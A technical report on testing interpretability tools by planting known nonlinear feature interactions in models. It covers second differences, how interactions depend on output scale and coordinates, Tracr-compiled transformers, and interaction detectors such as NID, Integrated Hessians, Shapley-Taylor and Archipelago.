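# Planting known nonlinear interactions in models to test interpretability tools

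## Why interpretability tools are tested on models with known workings

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a large numerical function whose parameters come from an automatic training process. Its developers specify how it learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. An interpretability tool explains some part of a network's behaviour, for instance by listing the inputs that mattered or diagramming the internal parts that produced the output. An ordinary model comes with no record of its mechanism, so researchers have nothing to check the explanation against.

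Researchers have tried to evaluate explanations without knowing the model's true workings, with mixed results. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for judging explanations, in 41 families. Many of these measure how well an explanation reproduces the model's output, but two contradictory explanations can both do that well. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, trace part of the trouble to the lack of a precise notion of a valid interpretation. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, point out that evaluation procedures are also hard to validate, because one has to see whether they separate true explanations from false ones, and nobody has the true explanation for the models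 of interest.

Researchers can test interpretability tools on a model whose mechanism is known, using that mechanism as the ground truth. This report concerns nonlinear interactions, in which the joint effect of two or more features of the input or of the model's internal state differs from the sum of their separate effects. A researcher plants such an interaction in a model and counts how often a tool reports it.

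### A transformer at work on one sentence

Most language models are transformers. To continue the text "The first letter of January is" with "J", a transformer first splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words). It keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back, so after L layers the vector at a position equals the token's initial encoding plus everything layers 1 to L added there.

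Two kinds of component do the adding: attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention head computes a weight for each pair of positions and copies information between them in proportion to that weight. In the example, the vector at "is" starts with no information about January, so some head has to copy it there. An MLP layer works on each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and passes it through a nonlinear function. The original transformer used the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

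The residual stream is a sum, but the effects of its parts need not add up, because each term is a nonlinear function of what came before it. Suppose attention heads have brought two pieces of information to the position of "is". Let a be 1 if the text is about a word's first letter and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the word is January and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1) then gives 1 when both are present and 0 in the other three cases. A real model would probably spread this computation over many neurons and heads, but the toy neuron shows how the effect of one input can depend on the other. Attention can also produce interactions, because it multiplies a weight that depends on one set of features by content that depends on another.

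In this example, a and b are features. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations (the model's internal values) that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. In practice, researchers mostly look for directions in this space rather than individual neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. This remains a hypothesis for large language models.

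A circuit is the subset of components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. Here it would contain the heads that fetch "first letter" and "January", the neuron that combines them, and the route from that neuron to the output "J".

To find out whether a component belongs to the circuit, researchers intervene on it. Ablation removes its contribution, typically by setting it to zero or to an average value. Patching replaces an activation with its value on another input. For example, one could run the model on "The first letter of March is", save the output of the head that fetches the month, and insert it into the January run. If the answer shifts from "J" towards "M", the head's output causally influences which month the model uses. This does not prove that the head belongs to the circuit, however. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic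 Interpretability in NLP*, describe a counterexample in which patching changed the answer through a route the model had not been using before the intervention.

### The tools under test

Three families of tools matter for what follows.

Attribution methods, such as SHAP and LIME, give each part of the input a score for its importance to one prediction. Many estimate how much the output changes when one part is missing.

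Circuit discovery methods search a model for the components and connections that produce a behaviour. ACDC patches connections one at a time and discards those with little effect, while edge attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from gradients.

A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions, only a few of which are needed at a time to approximate a model's activations as a weighted sum. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary for one layer, while a crosscoder learns one for several layers together.

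Researchers often use the second and third families in sequence. On Transformer Circuits Thread, its site for interpretability research, Anthropic's team describes an approach that first identifies the features, then the circuits through which they interact. A planted interaction would have to show up in the second step.

### Why interactions need a test of their own

A tool can do well on most of a model's computation and still fail on interactions, because many tools score one item at a time. The table shows three rules that two features, A and B, might follow to determine an output. All three give 0 when both features are absent and 1 when both are present.

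| Rule | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Drop on removing A | Drop on removing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns show each feature's score when a tool starts from the full input and removes one feature at a time. Under the first rule, the two scores add up to the true total of 1. Under the second, which is the toy neuron's rule, they add up to 2. Under the third, they add up to 0, and both features look irrelevant although the output depends on them entirely. The third rule is realistic, since Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that redundant pathways can make a feature the model uses appear dispensable under ablation.

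One also cannot recover the interaction from the single scores afterwards. For the second row, an additive function could also give 1 with both features and 0 with either one alone, provided it gave −1 with neither. Only a run with both features removed can distinguish the two functions, and a tool that changes one thing at a time never does that run.

Gradient methods have a related problem. At the toy neuron, the gradient gives each feature a score of 1 when both are present and 0 when both are absent, where the ReLU is flat. The true joint effect is 1 in either case. Barez and colleagues accordingly list as a limitation of edge attribution patching that its scores may not fully capture nonlinear or interaction effects.

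If a sparse dictionary reconstructs every activation in a model perfectly, this shows that the activations are weighted sums of features. The linear interaction assumption can still fail. This is the assumption that the model's later computation treats the features separately, so that the effect of several features together is roughly the sum of their single effects. In the January example, the information that will become "J" is at first stored at a different position from "is". A crosscoder may well have a feature for "J" at "is" after the attention heads have run, but that feature only records the result. It does not explain how the model located "January" or how it extracted a first letter rather than, say, the number of days, and the reconstruction error does not measure this gap.

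The gap becomes visible when one tries to predict a layer's output from its features one at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses the resulting error as a measure of interaction. In *PolySAE*, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues raise a different objection, about the reconstruction itself. They argue that with a purely additive dictionary, one cannot tell whether "Starbucks" is a composition of the features "star" and "coffee" or just the two occurring together. The dictionary then tends to give the compound its own feature, which hides the interaction. Standard evaluations would not catch this. Fillingham and five co-authors (2025), introducing the SCALAR benchmark, observe that current evaluations measure the performance of individual autoencoders but not the interactions between their features.

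The best evidence here on how much nonlinear interactions matter in real models is mixed. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 most active dictionary features on each prompt, kept or removed random subsets of them, and recorded how the output changed. For three language models and six behaviours, they tested how well a sum of single-feature effects predicted the ranking of subsets not used in the fit. The additive prediction had an average correlation of 0.978 with the true ranking, which leaves little for interactions to explain. Adding terms for pairs of features raised the average to 0.996 and improved the prediction in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. In a separate experiment, which combined steering directions on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, the gain was much larger, from 0.587 to 0.779.

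So the additive picture is often a good approximation, at least for features picked because they are strongly active. This is a reason to test for interactions separately. If interactions account for a small share of the variation, a tool can miss all of them and still get an excellent overall score, and the missed ones may include the interaction that an auditor cares about.

### Three kinds of ground truth

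"Known workings" can mean three different things, and a good score means something different for each.

The simplest test model is a known formula, where the interactions between inputs can be worked out by arithmetic. If one applies a tool to the formula itself, its results can be checked against exact answers. The same approach works for dictionaries, if one generates artificial activations from a known set of directions. One can then compute the percentage of features recovered, which is impossible on a real language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment of this sort with 128 known features, in which one type of sparse autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time and only 23.4% when it could use 50.

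A network trained on data from the formula may learn something else, so the formula describes the data but not necessarily the network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features responsible for the correct label from the features that actually influence the model's prediction, and they argue for judging explanations by the second. Their procedure removes one component of the input at a time and treats the change in the model's output as that component's true importance. The resulting answer key lists single-removal scores, like the last two columns of the table, and has no entry for joint effects. A tool could therefore match it perfectly and still provide no information about interactions.

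When a model's internal mechanism is known, researchers can check whether a tool finds the right components. Knowing only a formula over the inputs is not enough for this check. Some researchers compile programs directly into a transformer's weights. Gupta and colleagues instead trained 86 small transformers so that designated components carry out designated steps and the remaining components do not affect the output. However, each of these models performs only one task, and according to the paper they have too few features to show superposition, which makes them a poor test for sparse dictionaries.

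The third kind is a known behaviour. *Pando* (2026) uses models whose behaviour follows a known decision tree, and scores a tool by how much it improves predictions of that behaviour on new cases, compared with studying inputs and outputs alone. This is close to what an auditor wants from a tool, but the score is weak evidence about mechanism. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) stresses that two models can behave identically while their internal mechanisms differ radically.

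If a network matches a formula on every input, including the altered inputs that a tool feeds it, the interactions between its inputs are the same as the formula's, however it computes its output. But two networks that match the same formula can have different interactions between their components. One might answer the January question with a neuron like the one above, which combines "first letter" and "January". Another might have a stored entry for the whole phrase, spread over several heads. A tool that reported the neuron would be right about the first network and wrong about the second, and no test of their behaviour would reveal the difference.

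## What a nonlinear interaction is and how it depends on the chosen coordinates

*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) traces the idea of interactions to 19th-century agricultural trials at Rothamsted in England, where John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert used factorial designs, experiments that include every combination of the treatments. Many researchers preferred to investigate one question at a time, but in the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher objected that only factorial designs give any information about interactions. His objection applies equally to a tool that ablates one component at a time.

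### The second difference

Let f(a, b) be the output when feature A has the value a and feature B has the value b, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The second difference is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

The interaction between A and B is their joint effect, f(1,1) − f(0,0), minus the effect of each one alone. Algebraically, this equals the change in A's effect when B is switched on, so it does not matter which feature is treated as modifying the other.

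*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) illustrates interaction with data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people exposed to neither tobacco nor asbestos, 0.95% for smokers, 0.67% for people exposed to asbestos, and 4.50% for people exposed to both. The second difference is 4.50 − 0.95 − 0.67 + 0.11 = 2.99 percentage points, so the baseline and the two separate effects add up to only about a third of the risk for people exposed to both.

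When outputs are 0 or 1, the standard logical rules give whole numbers. AND is the earlier "both are necessary" rule, OR is the earlier "either is enough" rule, and XOR is true when exactly one input is present.

| Rule | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

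Under XOR, A raises the output by 1 when B is absent and lowers it by 1 when B is present, so the presence of B changes A's effect by −2. Any function of two 0/1 inputs can be written as c + αa + βb + γab, where γ is this change in effect, or second difference. In this sense, the product ab is the only kind of two-way interaction between 0/1 features, and the rules differ in the size and sign of γ and in their constant and linear terms.

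The sign often causes confusion because ablation studies start from the full input and measure damage. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) takes the damage from removing two groups of components together and subtracts the damage from removing each one alone. The result is −γ, which is +1 for OR, where each input backs up the other, and −1 for AND.

Inputs that take more than two values need a definition that covers the whole function. Under the usual definition, given by Tsang and colleagues, two inputs interact if the function cannot be written as a sum of two parts, one that leaves out the first input and one that leaves out the second. If the function is smooth, the mixed partial derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ replaces the second difference. It measures how fast the slope in x₁ changes as x₂ changes. It is 0 everywhere for the sum x₁ + x₂ and 1 everywhere for the product x₁x₂. Integrating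 it over a rectangle gives the second difference between the four corners.

Positive and negative regions can cancel in that integral. For example, sin(x₁ + x₂) is not additive, and its second difference is −2 when both inputs move from 0 to π/2, but 0 when they move from 0 to π. A single second difference of zero therefore does not prove that a function is additive. The derivative-based definition avoids this problem by averaging the squared derivative over the inputs.

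The mixed derivative can miss interactions in neural networks that use ReLUs. For example, the toy neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) is constant on one side of the line a + b = 1 and a plain sum on the other, so its mixed derivative is 0 on both sides and does not exist on the line itself. Yet the second difference between the corners of the unit square is 1. The interaction comes entirely from the kink along the line, which a randomly chosen point will almost never hit. Tsang and colleagues note that the derivative definition does not apply to networks with piecewise-linear functions such as the ReLU. Detecting interactions in these networks requires comparing outputs at points some distance apart.

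The three-way interaction of features A, B and C is the second difference of A and B with C present, minus their second difference with C absent. If the output is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, these second differences are 1 and 0, so the three-way interaction is 1. If the output is 1 when an odd number of the three features are present and 0 otherwise, the second differences are 2 and −2, so the three-way interaction is 4.

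The calculation takes eight runs for three features and 2^k for k features. Searching pairs first can miss a three-way interaction. With the three-way AND, every pair has a second difference of 0 if the search starts from an input with all three features absent. Three-way terms occur in real language models. Erramilli removed three groups of attention heads from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, in various combinations, and found a three-way residual of 0.32 logits after accounting for the single groups and the pairs.

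### Nonlinearity, correlation and co-activation

A function can be nonlinear without any interaction. In x₁² + sin(x₂), both inputs have curved effects, but neither effect depends on the other input. Nonlinearity and interaction coincide only when the inputs are 0/1, because a function of a single 0/1 input has just two points, and a straight line can always pass through both.

Correlation is a property of the inputs, whereas an interaction is a property of the function that acts on them. A tool that scores features by how well they predict an outcome mixes the effects of the two. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives an example with two cases. In the first, Y = X₁ + X₂, and the inputs are independent and normally distributed. In the second, Y = X₁ + X₂ + √6·X₁X₂, and the inputs have a correlation of 0.5. In both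 cases, each input alone explains half of the variance of Y, and the two together explain all of it. In the second case, the interaction makes the pair more informative than the sum of its parts, the correlation makes it less informative, and the two effects cancel exactly. Measuring the predictive power of each subset of features therefore can't distinguish the cases, however much data is used.

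Two features co-activate if they tend to be present on the same inputs, regardless of what they do there. "New" and "York" may co-activate constantly while each adds its own contribution to some output, and two features that rarely co-activate may interact strongly when they do. If A and B only ever occur together, the data contain f(0,0) and f(1,1) but not f(1,0) or f(0,1), so the second difference could be anything. Erramilli points out that interventions have the same problem when they always change two components together, because the two single effects and the pair effect then produce identical measurements. Separating them requires an intervention that sets one feature without the other, which may put the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text.

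### How well an additive fit can hide an AND

A second difference measures the size of an interaction at only four points. Researchers commonly measure how much the interaction matters over a whole set of inputs by fitting the best sum of single-feature effects and calculating the share of the output's variance that remains. König and colleagues call what remains the pure interaction.

For an AND one can work this out by hand. Suppose A and B are independent and each is on with probability p. Their product AB has the mean p² and the variance p² − p⁴, which equals p²(1 − p)(1 + p). The best additive fit is

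p² + p(A − p) + p(B − p),

and its error is exactly (A − p)(B − p). This error averages to zero for each fixed value of A and for each fixed value of B, so no function of A alone or B alone can reduce it. The fit has two independent terms, each with the variance p³(1 − p). Dividing 2p³(1 − p) by the total variance leaves 2p/(1 + p).

So if each feature is on half the time, a model with no interaction term explains two thirds of the variance of a pure AND. If each is on 90% of the time, it explains 95%. The same method gives the figures for OR and XOR.

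| Share of variance an additive fit explains | p = 1/2 | p = 1/3 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 67% | 50% | 2% |
| OR | 67% | 80% | 99.5% |
| XOR | 0% | 20% | 98% |

XOR with fair inputs is the extreme case. The effect of A is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so it averages to zero, and so does the effect of B. Neither input has a main effect, so a method that ranks features by their average effect would discard both before testing pairs.

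The last column matters most for sparse dictionaries, whose features are usually off. An AND of rare features is easy to find only if it is the whole output, in which case an additive fit does badly. If the output is A + B + AB, with an interaction as large as either separate effect, the additive fit explains 99.5% of the variance at p = 0.01, because A and B are both on too rarely for the interaction to affect the total much.

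Even at p = 1/2, the additive fit to A + B + AB explains 95% of the variance, a correlation of 0.97. Ma, Mei and Sala's additive predictions for real language models reached about the same correlation. The comparison is rough because they worked with many features at a time and measured rank correlation. Still, it suggests that additive predictions can score this well even when some interactions are as large as the effects of single features.

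*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows how planting interactions without doing this arithmetic can go wrong. Its method repeatedly subtracts the mean of each row and column from a table of interaction effects and adds those means to the main effects, until every row and column mean is zero. The model's predictions stay the same. For fair 0/1 inputs, AND and OR end up with the same main effects and with interactions of equal size and opposite sign.

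Lengerich and colleagues applied the method to an earlier study that had planted interactions between genetic variants in artificial data, to test whether random forests (a method that combines many decision trees) would find them. One planted rule, "interaction only", was the product ab. Another, "synergistic", was a + b + ab. After the adjustment, the two rules had equally strong interactions, but the main effects were 0.5 in the first and 1.5 in the second. Lengerich and colleagues read the study's results as showing that random forests find an interaction more readily when its features also have strong main effects, although the study had seemed to show that forests are poor at learning interactions.

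The division of variance between main effects and interactions depends on how often each feature is on and whether the features are correlated, but the second difference depends on neither. An additive function has a second difference of zero, so subtracting any additive part from a function leaves its second difference unchanged.

### Dependence on the output scale

A language model assigns each possible next token a number called a logit, then converts the logits to probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, the difference between their logits is the log of the odds, and converting that difference to a probability gives an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

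Suppose this difference is −4 at baseline and each of two features adds 2. The four values are −4, −2, −2 and 0, so the second difference is 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.018, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.5, and their second difference is about +0.28. On the log-probability scale, which language-model researchers also use, it is about −0.46. The same two features in the same model therefore have no interaction, a positive one or a negative one, depending on the scale the researcher uses for the output.

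The second difference in probability also depends on the baseline. It is exactly 0 if the baseline is −2 instead of −4, and −0.28 if the baseline is 0. Two additive features can therefore look like an OR when the prompt already makes the answer likely, and like an AND when the prompt makes it unlikely.

Statisticians have long known that in a logistic model, a zero coefficient on the interaction term does not imply a zero interaction in probability, as the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a work on statistical models of social networks, calls an interaction "conceptual" if the model contains a term for it before the curve is applied, and "mechanical" if it comes only from the curve. In the example above, the whole +0.28 is mechanical.

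Applying a nonlinear function to a model's output can also turn a few interactions into many. Biologists call interactions between mutations epistasis. *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis* (2023) starts from a hidden fitness function with only a few interactions and passes it through an increasing nonlinear function, which produces measurements with a dense set of interactions. If a researcher planted three interactions in a model's logits but scored a tool on probabilities, the tool could correctly report dozens of others, which the researcher would count as false alarms because they aren't in the answer key.

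Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the output makes the effects additive. The product x₁x₂ of two positive numbers is removable because its logarithm is log x₁ + log x₂. With two 0/1 features, an increasing transformation can make the effects additive whenever each feature strictly raises the output both with and without the other. An exact AND fails this condition because A has no effect without B, and no strictly increasing transformation can make a zero effect positive. XOR also fails because the direction of A's effect depends on B. The graded AND in the example above, with probabilities 0.018, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.5, is removable. Real networks probably contain many more graded rules than exact ones.

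Removable interactions can also be real. Berrington de González and Cox warn that accepting only reversals of effect as evidence would mean overlooking interesting and important interactions. They also advise against removing an interaction by moving to a scale that nobody can interpret.

### Dependence on the coordinates

The features themselves are the other half of the description, and one can redraw them as well. For example,

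x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

This function is a pure interaction in x₁ and x₂, but it is additive in their sum and difference, with a curved effect for each. If x₁ and x₂ measure two pollutants, there is a reason to prefer these original inputs. If they are directions in a network's activation space, preferring them requires an argument, because a rotated set of axes describes the same vectors equally well.

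Choosing coordinates includes choosing where each input's zero is. Lengerich and colleagues consider functions such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, which has two main effects and an interaction. It equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, so the main effects disappear if both inputs are measured from −1. The coefficient of the product is 1 either way, but other interactions can change with the zero point. For the toy neuron, the second difference is 1 when both inputs go from 0 to 1, but 0 when both go from 1 to 2, because the neuron is already on and only adds its inputs.

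Changing the reference point can even make opposite rules look alike. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares an OR on an input where both features are active with an AND on an input where only one is. Both have the same pairwise Shapley interaction value, which averages second differences over reference inputs. But in the OR case each feature can substitute for the other, while in the AND case the missing feature blocks the one that is present.

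The clearest demonstration of dependence on coordinates inside a transformer comes from Erramilli, who used models built with Tracr. Tracr compiles small programs into transformer weights and labels the internal coordinates that hold each program variable. Erramilli compiled three programs that read sequences of the symbols A, B and C. One reports a property of the current symbol and serves as a control. The other two detect an A followed by a B, but one stores the answer as a number and the other as true or false. Running all 243 possible sequences gave 1,215 positions at which the detectors produced an answer.

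Erramilli then described the same models in two sets of coordinates. The native set contains every variable that the compiler created, including the finished "A followed by B" detector. The restricted set contains only the variables available before the model forms the conjunction, which are labels for the current and previous symbols. Erramilli fitted an additive model in each set of coordinates and measured R², the share of variance it explained on held-out examples.

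For the control program, the additive model fit perfectly with both the native feature set and a set containing only the current symbol. For the two detectors, it fit perfectly with the native set, which already contained the finished answer, but explained only about half of the variance with the restricted set. This is close to the value given by the formula 2p/(1 + p), where p is the probability that each of the two conditions holds, about a third with three symbols. When Erramilli added products of pairs of features, R² returned to 1.0, and the fit selected the intended term, "previous symbol is A" times "current symbol is B".

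Erramilli also ran a write-back test on the residual stream just before the final readout, because predicting the detector's value well does not prove that the model uses it. The intact models had an output R² of 1.00. Deleting the detector's coordinates lowered it to −0.51 in the true/false program and about −0.05 in the numeric one. (A negative R² is worse than always guessing the mean.) Erramilli then rebuilt the deleted coordinates from the restricted features and wrote them back. The output R² recovered to only about 0.55 in both programs with the additive reconstruction, but to 1.00 with the pair products.

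The write-back scores are more informative than the reconstruction scores. For the true/false program, the additive reconstruction mostly captured the common case in which the pattern is absent and missed the rare case that determines the output, yet it still matched the detector's coordinates with an R² of 0.93. The figure of −0.51, however, is an artefact, because the program stores "true" and "false" in separate coordinates, and setting both to zero produces a state that never occurs when the model runs normally.

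This experiment is limited because the compiler labeled which directions hold the inputs of the conjunction and which hold its result, and in a trained model nobody knows this in advance. Erramilli also edited only the last step before the readout, so the test does not show that a reconstruction would work if written into an earlier layer. Neither limit weakens the main result, since the program was identical in both descriptions and only the coordinates changed. The additive description in the native set placed the conjunction upstream, in the step that computes the detector, rather than removing it.

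### Whether this makes interactions arbitrary

A planted interaction is therefore ground truth only relative to a stated set of features, a baseline and an output scale. A sceptic could go further and argue that if a model is additive under one description but not under another, "this model contains an interaction" is not a fact about the model, and an answer key only records its author's preferences.

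Much of the statistical literature partly supports the sceptical view that interactions depend on the choice of scale or coordinates. VanderWeele and Knol report that if two exposures both affect an outcome, there must be an interaction on either the additive or the multiplicative scale, so they call it "relatively uninteresting" to say that there is an interaction on some scale. The dependence on coordinates is even greater, because one can make any function additive by including its own output among the features. Berrington de González and Cox suggest that when the factors are coordinates and other coordinate systems may be easier to interpret, it may be best to study the function as a whole instead of dividing it into main effects and interactions.

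The argument works only against claims that leave the features, baseline or scale unspecified. Once all three are fixed, four runs of the model determine the second difference, and anyone who repeats them will get the same number. Erramilli's two results, fully additive and about half additive, are compatible because they measure different things about the same program.

The purpose of the measurement can determine which scale to use. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in people with one genotype and from 4% to 10% in people with another. The drug multiplies the chance by 2.5 in both groups, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale. But 100 doses would produce three extra cures in the first group and six in the second, which only the difference scale shows. Similarly, someone who wants to know how often a model will produce a dangerous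 answer should measure interactions in probability, including those the output curve creates. To learn how the model combines two pieces of information, they should look at logits or internal activations, where the output curve does not create interactions.

The natural restriction on coordinates is to use only features that exist before the model combines them, as in Erramilli's restricted set. This rules out including the answer as a coordinate. Planting has an advantage over studying an ordinary model here, because a person who compiles a conjunction into a network knows what went into it, while a person who only trains a network to compute one does not.

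The sceptic's objection still applies to scoring. Suppose a tool examines the Tracr model and reports that a single feature, "A followed by B", drives the output. In the native coordinates, this completely and correctly describes the readout, but a test that requires the pair "previous symbol is A" and "current symbol is B" would record a miss. That score is fair if the test is meant to measure whether the tool finds how the model computes the conjunction, but not if it is meant to measure whether the tool finds how the model uses it.

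## Detecting interactions between inputs when the true function is known

In the oldest test of an interaction detector, a researcher generates data from a formula, trains a model on the data and uses the detector to identify which inputs interact. One formula that researchers still use appeared in 2004, long before transformers.

Most detectors give each pair of inputs an interaction strength rather than a yes or no. They are usually scored by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen interacting pair gets a higher strength than a randomly chosen non-interacting pair. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUC doesn't depend on how strong a pair must be for the tool to report it, so it is not a detection rate.

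### Four detectors

Neural Interaction Detection (NID) reads interactions off a network's weights without running the network. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, start from the fact that the output layer only adds. Two inputs can therefore interact only if their paths through the network meet at a hidden neuron first. For neuron i in the first hidden layer and a set S of inputs, NID computes

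strength = zᵢ × (smallest |Wᵢⱼ| among the inputs j in S),

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to neuron i. The factor zᵢ bounds how strongly the neuron can affect the output. To get it, one multiplies the absolute weights along each path from the neuron to the output and adds up the paths. NID uses the smallest weight because a neuron with one large weight and one near zero hardly combines anything. The strength of a pair is the sum over all first-layer neurons. For larger sets, NID avoids an exponential search by considering only the two inputs with the largest weights at each neuron, then the three largest, and so on.

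Integrated Hessians works with derivatives instead of weights. It extends Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that multiplies each feature's change from a baseline x′ by the average slope along the straight line from x′ to the input x. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply this procedure to its own result, which gives the contribution of feature j to the contribution of feature i:

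Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ,

with the derivative taken at the point x′ + αβ(x − x′). All the Γ values, including a main effect Γᵢᵢ for each feature, add up to f(x) − f(x′). In a ReLU network the mixed derivative is zero almost everywhere, so Janizek and colleagues first replace each ReLU with the smooth function (1/k)·log(1 + e^(kx)), called SoftPlus, which approaches the ReLU as k grows. The network needs no retraining.

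The Shapley-Taylor index, which Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal introduced in 2020, needs no derivatives. Let δᵢⱼ(T) be the second difference of features i and j when the features in T have their actual values and all others have baseline values. With n features, the index for a pair is

(2/n) Σ δᵢⱼ(T) / C(n − 1, |T|),

where the sum runs over all subsets T of the other features, and C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| items from n − 1. This is a weighted average of second differences, and with only two features it is the second difference itself. Applied to an AND of three features, it gives each of the three pairs 1/3. The sum has 2ⁿ⁻² terms, so for more than a few dozen features one has to estimate it from a sample of subsets.

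Archipelago, introduced by Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, uses only two of those subsets. Its detection step, ArchDetect, computes a pair's second difference once with all other features at their actual values and once with all of them at the baseline, then averages the squares of the two results to get the pair's strength. Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs into larger sets and gives each set a separate attribution score, which is the output with only that set present minus the output at the baseline.

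The attribution score deliberately includes main effects, since interactions alone can mislead readers. In the phrase "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the negative words interact positively with one another, because each additional one lowers the sentiment score by less. A reader who sees a positive number next to "bad, awful" may conclude that the model is broken.

### One example through the detectors

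Consider two neurons whose inputs, a and b, are each 0 or 1. The first is the earlier AND neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1). The second is ReLU(a + b), which only adds its inputs, giving 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four combinations. Suppose both inputs are 1 and the baseline sets both to 0.

NID gives the AND neuron a strength of 1 × min(1, 1) = 1. It gives the adding neuron the same strength, because the two differ only in their bias (the constant −1), which the NID formula doesn't include.

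Integrated Hessians integrates along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The AND neuron has its kink halfway along this path, and as SoftPlus approaches the ReLU, the double integral tends to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17. Counting the pair in both orders gives 0.35. The remaining 0.65 of the output goes to the two main effects, although neither feature has any effect alone. The adding neuron has its kink at the baseline, where the factor αβ is zero, so its interaction tends to zero.

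| Detector | ReLU(a + b − 1) | ReLU(a + b) |
|---|---|---|
| True second difference | 1 | 0 |
| NID | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians, both orders | 0.35 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 0 |
| ArchDetect | 1 | 0 |

NID's false alarm could easily occur in practice. A network that has to add two inputs can send both through one neuron or give each its own. To remove unimportant connections, NID relies on training that penalises the absolute size of the weights. That penalty favours the shared neuron because it needs only three weights of size 1, while two separate neurons need four.

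### The ten-function suite

Tsang and colleagues tested NID on ten formulas with ten inputs each. One of them is

1/(1 + x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + √exp(x₄ + x₅) + |x₆ + x₇| + x₈x₉x₁₀.

They generated 30,000 data points per formula, trained networks with four hidden layers on a third of them, and counted every pair of inputs within a larger interaction as a true interaction. For comparison, they ran two methods that test only for products of inputs (ANOVA and the hierarchical lasso), a rule-based method (RuleFit), and Additive Groves, which checks whether a model made of decision trees gets worse when it is prevented from combining two given inputs.

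| Detector (AUC) | F₂ | F₄ | F₅ | F₆ | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way ANOVA | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Hierarchical lasso | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| RuleFit | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Additive Groves | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| NID, plain network | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| NID, separate main effects | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

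The methods in the last two rows have the same average but fail on different functions. F₂ and F₄ contain main effects, which the plain network represented together with other inputs, and NID reported these effects as interactions. To prevent this, Tsang and colleagues added a small separate network for each input and summed their outputs with the main network's, so that the small networks could represent the main effects. This raised the AUC on both functions.

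The same remedy made detection worse on F₆. This function includes the term √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), which three separate parabolas approximate well. The small networks learned the parabolas, and NID then found little or no interaction among the three inputs. These inputs form three of the function's eight true pairs. A detector that missed the term completely, ranking these three pairs below all false pairs and the other five above them, would have an AUC of 5/8, or about 0.63. The observed AUC of 0.70 is close to that.

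It is hard to call this miss an error of NID, because the network had apparently learned something close to a sum, and NID described the network. The cause of the false alarms on F₂ and F₄ is less clear. Either the plain networks computed small interactions that the formulas lack, or they added correctly through shared neurons, as in the example above. Measuring second differences on the trained networks would show which explanation is right.

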